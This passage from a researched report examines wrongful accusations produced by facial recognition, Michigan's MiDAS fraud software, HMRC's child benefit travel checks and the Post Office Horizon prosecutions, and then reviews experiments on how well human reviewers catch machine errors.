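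The article calls for a person to review the case before an account is closed, since closure is where a mistake does the most harm, but it does not specify how much time or evidence that person needs. An employee who sees three earlier reports on a grocer may treat them as three separate grounds for suspicion and approve the closure, even though software filed all three about the same deposits.

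## Facial recognition matches that led to wrongful arrests

A facial recognition match can put someone in jail within weeks, while a bank's report may sit in a database for years. On 14 July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,000 miles away, suspected her of bank fraud because a facial recognition search had linked her to a photograph. She spent 163 days in jail. She says she had never been to North Dakota before officers took her there.

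### From a fake ID to a warrant

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photograph on a fake ID through Clearview AI, a commercial service that searches billions of pictures collected from the internet. According to Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, the result was a "potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps". West Fargo police shared it with Fargo's detectives, who had asked for it.

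A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). Most of the dates below come from a police timeline that Coen (2026) published in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
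|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Fargo police | Sent the case to the State's Attorney, the local prosecutor |
| 1 July | State's Attorney's Office | Charged Lipps |
| 1 July | A North Dakota judge | Signed the arrest warrant and authorised extradition |
| 14 July | Officers in Tennessee | Arrested her |
| 30 October | Cass County Jail, in Fargo | Took her into custody |
| 12 December | Her public defender | Told the prosecutor about evidence that could clear her |
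| 19 December | A Fargo detective and the prosecutor | Interviewed her for the first time |
| 23 December | The detective, the prosecutor and a judge | Agreed to dismiss the charges |
| 24 December | Cass County Jail | Released her |

In March 2026 Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, defended the arrest by pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had found probable cause. "This is the criminal justice system at work," he said. On 24 March he acknowledged mistakes, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). His detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had submitted the surveillance photographs along with the ID. Zibolski explained that someone who carries a fake ID isn't necessarily the person pictured on it. The software could have correctly recognised a stranger whose face the fraudster had put on the card.

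The error seems to have reached the prosecutor and the judge. FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* summarises the charging documents as stating that the authorities had used facial recognition to identify Lipps as the suspect in the surveillance videos. If the documents describe the identification that way, neither official could have found the mistake by reading them more carefully. Both had the authority to stop the case but lacked the evidence needed for meaningful human review.

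West Fargo police had the same match but charged nobody because their detectives did not think they had enough evidence. According to the complaint in Lipps's lawsuit, Fargo detective Lucas Heck requested a warrant for her.

### Eleven days to clear her

Lipps's public defender obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The prosecution dropped the case eleven days after hearing about the records, but by then she had been in jail for five months. Her lawyers say the police knew where she lived, but they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. In the complaint, they also say that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

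The match may not explain all of her time in jail. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, where authorities were also handling alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. Fargo police say they couldn't determine whether the alleged violations or a dispute over extradition caused the delay. Her lawyers have seen an email, dated the day of her arrest, notifying North Dakota officers that Tennessee was holding her. She then spent 55 days in Cass County because she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Fargo police say they did not know she was there for the first 36 of those days because the jail had no easy way to notify them.

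Lipps says she lost her home, her car and other belongings. In September 2026 she sued the city and Heck for $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit. She has so far received no compensation from the city, and the department has not cleared her. The charges were dismissed without prejudice, and the interim police chief told A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that prosecutors could refile them if new evidence supported it.

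### Why a search always finds somebody

A face search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with similar lists for every face in a database, and ranks the stored faces by how close they are to the probe. The officer sees the top of the ranking, which may be a few people or several hundred. Some systems leave out faces below a minimum score, but the score measures only resemblance. The top-ranked person may not be the offender, and nobody on the list is if the offender is not in the database.

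The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how police in the St. Louis area searched for two men who had beaten a security guard on a train platform. They ran a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask through facial recognition software. The database held about 250,000 mug shots, so the search could find only people local police had already arrested. One of the candidates was Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the crime scene. His lawyer called the system "a search engine that is determined to give you a result".

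A bigger database is more likely to contain the offender, but it also contains closer lookalikes. Suppose one person in a million looks enough like the face in the probe image to fool a detective. A database of 250,000 people has roughly a one-in-five chance of including such a person. A database of a billion people would include about a thousand.

Comparing the two photographs again is a poor check on a match, because the software picked the candidate for a resemblance that the detective will probably notice too. In laboratory studies, even trained officials often mistake one unfamiliar face for another. Witnesses have the same difficulty, and their memories also fade. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that "of course they're going to pick him" if the software has found someone who looks just like the attacker.

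The guard in the St. Louis case had a brain injury and told officers that he remembered very little. When he was shown six photographs, he first put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective urged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, and the guard then chose Gatlin. That choice was the only evidence in the complaint against Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The lead detective admitted in court that he did not consider this a reliable way to identify a suspect.

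### Two arrests in Detroit

A video showed a man stealing watches from a shop. Michigan's facial recognition software returned hundreds of possible matches, and a trained state examiner picked out Robert Williams's licence photograph. She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips. Detroit police put his picture in a photo lineup for a witness, then arrested Williams, who was innocent.

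The department told Michigan Public that, after that arrest, it wrote a facial recognition policy requiring three independent sign-offs (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). Despite this policy, police later arrested Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Honovich (2023) notes in *False Facial Recognition Arrest Of Pregnant Women* that she was the first woman known to have been wrongly accused because of facial recognition. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, every wrongful facial recognition arrest in Detroit was based on a lineup built on a face match.

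Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and accepting new rules. *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), published by the ACLU, which represented him, describes those rules. Police may not hold a lineup based on a match alone and must first have other reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. A match and a lineup together are never enough to justify an arrest warrant. The detective must document the independent steps that established probable cause and get two supervisors to sign off. Lineups cannot reuse the photograph that the search returned, and officers may not tell the witness about the match.

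Analysts must also record the quality of the probe image and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database but were not returned by the search. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the search returns only one, the resemblance may come from the angle or the lighting in that picture. The police must give these forms to the prosecutor if anyone is charged, which may allow the defence to see them. The city also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

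### What the Post found

The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases that had led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the remaining 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules.

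These 23 departments had kept detailed records and were willing to share them, so they are not a random sample. A department counted among the 15 even if it rarely made such arrests, so the finding does not mean that two thirds of facial recognition arrests lacked other evidence. Some of the people arrested were probably guilty. In Florence, Kentucky, police made four arrests based on uncorroborated matches, and one of the suspects pleaded guilty to theft.

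The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in the United States, and by 2026 a lawyer at the ACLU counted 14. The true number could be much higher, because police rarely disclose a search, and only seven states explicitly required them to when the Post investigated. Sometimes the judge doesn't know about the search either. According to the ACLU of Georgia, a woman was jailed for six months after Maryland police hid their reliance on a false match when they applied for the warrant.

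Other evidence doesn't prevent a wrongful arrest if officers ignore it. In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery after a facial recognition match, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. The town later paid him $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

### The police case and the accuracy tests

Police value face searches because a search can produce a name when nothing else has. The St. Louis detective tried one after studying the videos, visiting homeless shelters and repeatedly calling the victim. Police also credit the technology with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. That investigation has produced more than 1,200 convictions, though federal investigators also gathered phone location data and social media posts. Older ways of identifying suspects have a poor record too. Mistaken witnesses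 contributed to the wrongful convictions in 986 US exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total.

The software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs, according to the Post. But federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people at up to 100 times the rate for white men. Seven of the eight people on the Post's list of wrongful arrests were Black. Nobody has independently tested how accurate the technology is in ordinary police work, where the images are often poor and an officer chooses from a list of possible matches.

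Even a perfect algorithm would leave several ways to arrest the wrong person. Suppose that the person in the probe image really is the offender in 90% of cases, that the offender's picture is in the database in 60%, that the software puts it on the candidate list in 90% of those, and that the examiner then picks it 80% of the time. If the examiner always names someone, the name is right in

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 39%

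of cases. Software that never missed a face would raise this to only 43%. Letting the examiner answer "none of these" would help more.

Jason Vernau was arrested in Miami and spent three days in jail after facial recognition software correctly identified him in a bank's surveillance footage. Police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, but the bank had mistakenly sent them a clip of Vernau cashing a genuine $1,500 cheque on the same day. A test of the algorithm would count the match as a success, because the error was in the choice of footage.

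### Evidence independent of the match

Police should not arrest anyone on a face match until they have evidence that would be unlikely to exist if the match were wrong. In the invented search, which names the right person 39% of the time, suppose a witness would pick the offender's photograph in 90% of cases and a close lookalike's in 80%. A positive identification then raises the probability of guilt only to about 42%. If phone records put the candidate at the bank during the fraud, and this would be true of 90% of guilty candidates but only 1% of innocent ones, the probability rises to about 98%.

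The evidence needed to check a match depends on how the match could be wrong. Phone records would have counted against Vernau, because he was at the bank. Checking the transaction time or his account would have cleared him. An alibi is useful, but the lack of one proves little. Gatlin could no longer show where he had been on the morning of the assault when police approached him eight months later.

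This rule will sometimes leave a guilty person free, particularly in cases with no fingerprints, phone data or reliable witness. Officers can still act on a match by interviewing the person or requesting records, which do far less harm than an arrest. Police had time for both in Lipps's case, since about two months passed between the crimes and the warrant.

Written warnings that a match is only a lead have not prevented wrongful arrests. ACLU of Maryland says that police had received such a warning in most of the known cases. Requiring more supervisors to sign off doesn't solve the problem either if they all see the same two photographs. The same limit applies to the second person whom EU law requires to check some matches. Detroit's rules are stronger because they specify what evidence doesn't count.

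Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, adopted on 25 March 2026, forbids arrests based solely on a match, bans searches through other police forces' systems and directs officers to submit every image of an incident. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must make sure that independent evidence supports the match. But the policy's examples of ways to substantiate an identity include a "review of open social media accounts" alongside interviews, phone data and bank records. A detective could meet the requirement by looking at more photographs of the suspect's face, as Fargo's police did with Lipps.

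## Software that accused people of fraud in Michigan and Britain

A detective, a prosecutor and a judge all handled Angela Lipps's case before her arrest. Michigan's unemployment agency used software without this kind of human involvement from October 2013 to August 2015. The software compared records, questioned claimants, found them guilty of fraud, fined them and collected the money from their wages. In two British cases, people took part at every step but still failed to stop the mistakes. Tax officials stopped child benefit for thousands of eligible families, and courts convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices over money that was missing only in the accounts.

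### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, with private contractors in 2011. The agency wanted the system to decide as many parts of a claim as possible. MiDAS cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

A ruling by the federal trial court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the steps the software followed. When a claimant's records did not match, the software raised a flag and sent the claimant a questionnaire. It then applied a logic tree, a fixed series of questions with a set outcome for each combination of answers. If the outcome was fraud, the software collected the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages, which means taking money from someone's pay before they receive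 it.

The agency created some of the mismatches itself. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its thirteen weeks. If a shop assistant earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, the average would be about $460 a week, and the assistant would appear to have been working throughout the claim.

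The questionnaire gave claimants a chance to explain this, but those who failed to return it or picked certain multiple-choice answers received a fraud finding, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Failing to reply is poor evidence of fraud, because an innocent person may also ignore the questions after moving house, finding work and no longer reading anything from the unemployment office. MiDAS also reviewed cases going back to 2007, according to Government Technology, so the questions could concern a job that had ended six years earlier.

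A finding of fraud immediately ended the claimant's right to benefits, and the software added a penalty even if the person had never received any. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) describes how most claimants learned of the finding after the appeal deadline, and how the agency did not answer its phone. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, so a dispute over $2,000 could become a debt of $10,000. About a year after the launch, the agency's fund of penalties and interest had grown from $3 million to more than $69 million. Michigan's agency made money from its false positives, at least until somebody challenged them, unlike a bank that reports an innocent customer.

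### What the error rates measure

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a partial review by the state, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. The review covered 22,427 of the 53,633 fraud cases the software had produced by then, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency then reviewed the rest, including cases that the software had started and staff had worked on. It published interim results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final results three months later in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

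| Who made the original finding | When the state reported | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Software alone | August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then staff | May 2017 (interim) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Software, then staff | August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The 44% should be compared with the 85%, since both come from the completed review, rather than with the 93% that often appears next to it. If the final count includes the cases from the first review, about 75% of the remaining computer-only findings were wrong.

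A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was owed the money. In most of the reversed cases, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people had received benefits that they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. The penalty was wrong in those cases, but a letter asking for repayment might have been right. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often didn't, so the 44% probably counts some real fraud as error.

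The error rate was about half as high when humans were involved, but nobody assigned the cases at random, and the ones that went to an investigator may have been stronger from the start. The figures also cover only people who received a fraud penalty, so they leave out anyone an investigator cleared. If the investigators' cases had started out as weak as the others, with 15 sound accusations in every 100, reaching 56% sound findings would have required clearing about 86% of the false accusations while keeping every true one. Some investigators may have been that accurate, but a difference in the cases is a simpler explanation.

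In the interim review of cases with staff involvement, the agency reversed 47.5% of the findings, and 72% of those reversals were due to averaged wages. Without them, the agency would have reversed about 13% of the findings. The investigators seem to have made most of their mistakes by working from the same misleading figures as the software. Another 15% of the reversals happened because the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. An investigator could have tried to reach the claimant before accusing anyone.

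The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and staff must now review every accusation, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). Claims then surged during the pandemic, many of them from criminals. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 fraud investigations open and had not paid the claims in nearly 80% of those cases, according to audit figures in Michigan Capitol Confidential. Even with human review, an unresolved flag could still delay someone's payment, and a shortage of reviewers makes the delay longer.

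### Cahoo and Bauserman

Claimants sued in federal and state courts, arguing that the agency had denied them due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing before the government takes someone's property. The federal case, *Cahoo*, named agency employees and the contractors who had helped build and install MiDAS. In 2019 the employees asked the Sixth Circuit for immunity. The judges let the due-process claims continue and rebuked officials for blaming a faulty program they themselves were "implementing, overseeing and continuing", according to the Sugar Law Center's *Seeking Accountability For Victims of Unemployment Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2019).

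Four years later, a divided panel of the same court reached a different result. It sharply criticised the state's use of the system but held that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). Officials therefore could not use the software as a defence, but their own part in running it was not enough to put them on trial.

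The state case, *Bauserman*, went better for the claimants. Dana Nessel had called the affair an "egregious act" while campaigning for attorney general in 2018. Once in office, she appealed to the Michigan Supreme Court to avoid paying damages and lost in the summer of 2022, according to Michigan Public (2022). She settled for $20 million that October. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. This was more than eight years after the automatic findings ended.

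About 3,000 people share the $20 million settlement (University of Michigan, 2024), or roughly $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. The agency says the errors led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, but most of them did not qualify because the settlement covers only people who had paid or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). The agency had said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million it should not have collected. Returning money the state wrongly took is hardly compensation, and someone who spent two years under a false accusation but never paid got nothing from the settlement.

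### Britain's child benefit checks

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, and many don't tell HMRC. In 2024 HMRC tried comparing claims with the Home Office's travel records to find parents who had left the country for at least twelve weeks and apparently not come back.

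The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes obvious gaps in the records. The records come from details that airlines send before a flight, so a family that cancels its holiday appears to have left. HMRC used only flight data, so parents seemed never to have returned if they flew to France and took the ferry home, or flew out of Belfast and came back through Dublin and across the land border.

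HMRC knew that the data could not establish where anyone lived. In the pilot, experienced staff first looked for recent wages in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), and dropped the case of anyone who was clearly still working in Britain. Before the full launch in August 2025, HMRC moved this check to the end of the process. It told the auditors that it had to use temporary staff, who were not experienced enough to judge the payroll records. In an answer to the UK Parliament (2025), a minister said the change was made "in order to streamline the process".

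The search period had also grown from one year to five without HMRC noticing, and some parents came under suspicion over trips they had made before the child was born. HMRC stopped the payments before it questioned the parents. For trips to most European countries, parents received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
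| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%), before any letter | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

So 59% of the 23,794 families turned out to be eligible. Both this figure and the 38% are slightly uncertain. HMRC later let parents confirm their eligibility over the phone without documents, so the 59% must include some who had really left. It also ended the claims of people who did not reply, so the 38% probably includes some eligible families who missed the letter. HMRC stopped these families' benefit but, unlike Michigan, did not add a fraud penalty.

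The dropped check explains only 5,327 of the 14,156 mistaken suspensions, though it has received most of the blame. The other 8,829 families would probably have lost their payments even if HMRC had kept the check, because payroll records don't cover people who are self-employed or out of work. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, those groups make up most of the cases. Even in the carefully run pilot, 39% of the parents whose payments HMRC stopped were eligible, but HMRC concluded from the 61% success rate that it could safely suspend payments first.

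HMRC had little to gain from stopping payments before claimants replied. Child Benefit is about £27 a week for a first child. If each of the 9,010 ineligible claimants had one child, waiting four weeks for a reply would have cost about £1 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered. HMRC puts the savings from the first rollout at £60 million. So in the threshold formula, the cost of a false negative was only a month's payments.

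HMRC corrected the problem quickly compared with the other cases. Calls from parents rose in early October, newspapers and a parliamentary committee took up the story, and HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of the month. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check after all, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It apologised, and by the end of December it had finished dealing with 93% of the eligible families. When it resumed in March 2026, it started with 50 families a week, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, made the payroll check the first step again and gave parents a month to respond before stopping payments.

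HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each suspension. In the week of 20 October, those staff opened 5,240 new cases. Under the definition used here, each was a human in the loop, but they had a travel record that HMRC knew to be unreliable and no longer had the payroll record that could have contradicted it.

### The Post Office prosecutions

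Post office branches, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters, did their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. If the cash in the till was less than Horizon's total, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable for the difference and often suspected theft, though faults in Horizon had caused many of the shortfalls. The Post Office used its own investigators to question subpostmasters and its own lawyers to prosecute them. Some were charged with false accounting because they had signed off accounts they knew did not balance so that they could open the next morning.

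The Post Office prosecuted 736 subpostmasters over 15 years, according to GRIP's *UK Lord Chancellor Alex Chalk asked to rule*. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the total at more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, which seems to include cases that other prosecutors brought. Many of the defendants went to prison. Others lost their businesses, homes and marriages, and at least seven people took their own lives (Hyde, 2026, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*).

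These cases had the human review that MiDAS lacked. Investigators interviewed the suspects, lawyers decided whether to charge them, and defendants could be tried by a judge and jury, with a barrister to represent them and a right to appeal. But the case usually began with a shortfall shown in Horizon, and for many defendants there was no other evidence that any money was missing. Investigators could have looked for the money in the subpostmaster's bank account or spending, and failure to find it should have raised doubts about the shortfall.

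Appeals overturned the convictions slowly, and the courts had cleared only 86 people when GRIP published its count. In January 2024, amid public anger after a television drama about the scandal, the government promised to clear the rest by legislation. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law that May. It quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group, provided they were for listed types of offence, such as theft or false accounting, and the branch had been using Horizon. Scotland passed its own Act.

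Quashing convictions without reviewing each one almost certainly cleared some thieves. Parliament accepted this because the alternative was to leave innocent people, some of them old, with criminal records while courts worked through hundreds of files. Judges had reason to be uneasy about a legislature overturning verdicts, but the courts had had two decades to correct them.

The Act does not cover the benefits department's prosecutions of about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud, which the Post Office supported. The department's own review of these cases was behind schedule in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

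### The presumption that the computer was working

Since 2000, English courts have assumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Before that, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who wanted to rely on a computer document had to show that the machine had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Parliament repealed it in 1999.

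A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). But the evidence of a fault is usually inside the system. Subpostmasters could dispute the figures, but the error logs belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and without them it was hard to explain which part of the software had failed. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that subpostmasters lacked the skills in computing and forensic accountancy to find a fault. In practice this reverses the burden of proof, and subpostmasters had to prove that no money was missing.

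How much the rule contributed to the convictions is less certain. GoActuary's *On Trusting Technology* includes a campaigner's observation that nobody seems to have quoted the presumption in any case against a subpostmaster. It may still have discouraged defence lawyers from questioning the reliability of the computer evidence. It is also not obvious that section 69 would have saved the defendants, since the Post Office could have called a witness from Fujitsu to swear that Horizon was working. The defence instead needed the list of known faults.

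There is a reasonable case for some kind of presumption, because phone records, speed cameras and breathalysers appear in a huge number of trials, and making prosecutors prove each time that the device works would slow the courts for little benefit. The Ministry of Justice therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or automated fraud detection, and excluding what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. That distinction seems about right. Under it, MiDAS findings and Horizon shortfalls would need proof.

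The ministry sought views from January to April 2025, but the presumption was still in force in March 2026. In a House of Lords debate that month, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing it with a rule that would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the minister believing that she would address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also described a letter from her on how other countries handle computer evidence. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German courts expect systems to have met formal tests, and the courts in both countries continue to function.

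The amendment's second condition is weak because a judge in 2005 might well have thought that nobody could reasonably challenge Horizon. Requiring prosecutors to hand over error logs, audits and a list of known faults before the court decided anything would do more good than changing the burden of proof. Baroness Kidron made much the same point when she asked the minister how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case without access to the system.

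### Reviewers who share the machine's evidence

No one reviewed Michigan's automatic findings. HMRC's staff and the investigators, lawyers and judges in the Post Office cases were all reviewers in a sense, but they had no independent information to check the computer's output against. Automation bias may have made matters worse, but even a suspicious juror could not have found a fault in Horizon from a printout of its totals.

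Involving more people in a decision can make a mistake harder to undo. When Michigan's agency accepted that its software had been wrong, it reversed about 34,000 automatic findings in roughly two years without needing anyone's permission. A conviction has the authority of everyone who took part in it, and each of them can point to the others, as Fargo's police chief did when he cited the prosecutor and the judge.

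Juries also saw only one subpostmaster at a time. The Post Office prosecuted nearly one a week, and that total should have seemed strange, because so many people with clean records were unlikely to turn to theft soon after getting new accounting software. It should also seem strange when an agency's penalty fund grows more than twentyfold in about a year. Someone has to look at the totals and have the power to stop the system, but in most of these cases only the people running the system could see them. HMRC found out in under three months, mainly because parents quickly noticed that their payments had stopped and phoned.

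### Who answered for it

In January 2017 Michigan moved the head of its unemployment agency, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to "special projects", the Associated Press reported. The agency's leaders were excused from a trial, and the state paid the $20 million.

It is hard to blame any one person at HMRC because no senior official was in charge of the intervention. Staff at a workshop in May 2025 decided to drop the payroll check and lengthen the form, and HMRC told the auditors that the staff had "felt empowered" to do so. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC takes the small sum as a sign that few people had serious complaints, but it could equally mean that few parents thought £63 was worth filling in another form.

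The Post Office belongs to the government, so taxpayers are paying for most of the damage. Hyde describes a slow and adversarial claims process, and says legal costs and repayments to litigation funders took a large part of some settlements. In February 2026 members of the House of Lords were still asking what Fujitsu had done to repay the public and the victims, according to Hansard. The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on the harm to the victims and their compensation, in July 2025. It left the question of blame to a later volume. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) has tracked the government's response to the inquiry's recommendations since March 2026, with an update on 13 October.

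Some subpostmasters had used an earlier program called Capture, which ran on floppy disks and also had faults. The government has agreed to compensate them, but not to quash their convictions as a group. According to Hansard, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had decided to oppose the first of their cases to reach the Court of Appeal. The woman in that case had already died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

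## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Michigan's figures can't show how much its investigators added, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. In an experiment, researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong, so they can count how many errors a reviewer catches. They can also compare the combined result with what the machine or the reviewer would have achieved alone.

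### Passport officers and lookalikes

Australia's passport office uses facial recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software searches existing passports for faces like the applicant's, and an officer decides whether any of them is the same person. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested that decision with real passport photographs. Participants compared each applicant's photo with eight similar faces, which the software had picked from more than a million. They had 18 seconds to choose the face that matched or say that none did. The applicant appeared in half of the 180 sets of faces.

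| Who checked the lists | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public, untrained | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists every day | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers scored slightly below 50%, the score someone would have got by answering "not there" every time and never catching a fraud. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, but years in the job made no difference. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had already found that officers did no better than students. When officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs.

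The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often, though they missed about as many real matches as everyone else. A person whom the software has wrongly matched needs a reviewer with that skill. But seven examiners are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and they may have been good at matching faces before their training.

The software in this test is more than a decade old, and better software would not necessarily make the officer's job easier. Participants made many mistakes even on lists that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that searching a million faces turns up strangers who are harder to tell from the applicant than the faces in a hand-picked lineup.

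### When real cases are rare

Half of the lists in the experiment contained a match, but by one estimate only about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. This matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched for target objects in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from about 7% to about 30%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports the same effect among radiologists and airport screeners. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a luggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

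People who rarely find anything give up searching sooner. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, adds that their expectations build slowly and depend more on long experience than on predictions of what is coming, so a manager who tells reviewers to expect more real cases this week will not change much. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in a test of 60 people to drifting attention. Some misses are hasty answers. In one experiment, people who could correct their last response caught many of their own mistakes, which supports giving reviewers an undo button.

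Real cases also make up 1% of what the reviewer sees at the invented chatbot company. In the earlier calculation, this reviewer missed about 50 of the 990 real planners, but at a 30% miss rate the reviewer would miss about 300. Reading a conversation is a different task from searching a picture, so this figure is only an illustration. But it suggests that a more precise classifier helps in two ways: it flags fewer innocent people, and it gives the reviewer enough real cases to stay alert.

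If nearly all the flags are correct, reviewers rarely see an innocent person. White and colleagues cite a photo identification experiment in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of the photographs failed to match. At the invented bank, 95% of flagged accounts belong to scammers, so an analyst who has just confirmed nineteen scammers may fail to notice that the twentieth customer is honest.

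When a category is vague, reviewers can make the opposite mistake and flag too much. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the tendency to miss rare targets with the tendency to stretch a category as examples of it become scarce. "Threatening" has a less definite meaning than "gun", so a moderator who hardly ever sees a serious threat may begin to count rude jokes as threats. Low base rates could therefore lead reviewers to miss weapons in images and to see too many threats in text. A company would have to test its own reviewers to find out which mistake they make.

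### Which advice people follow

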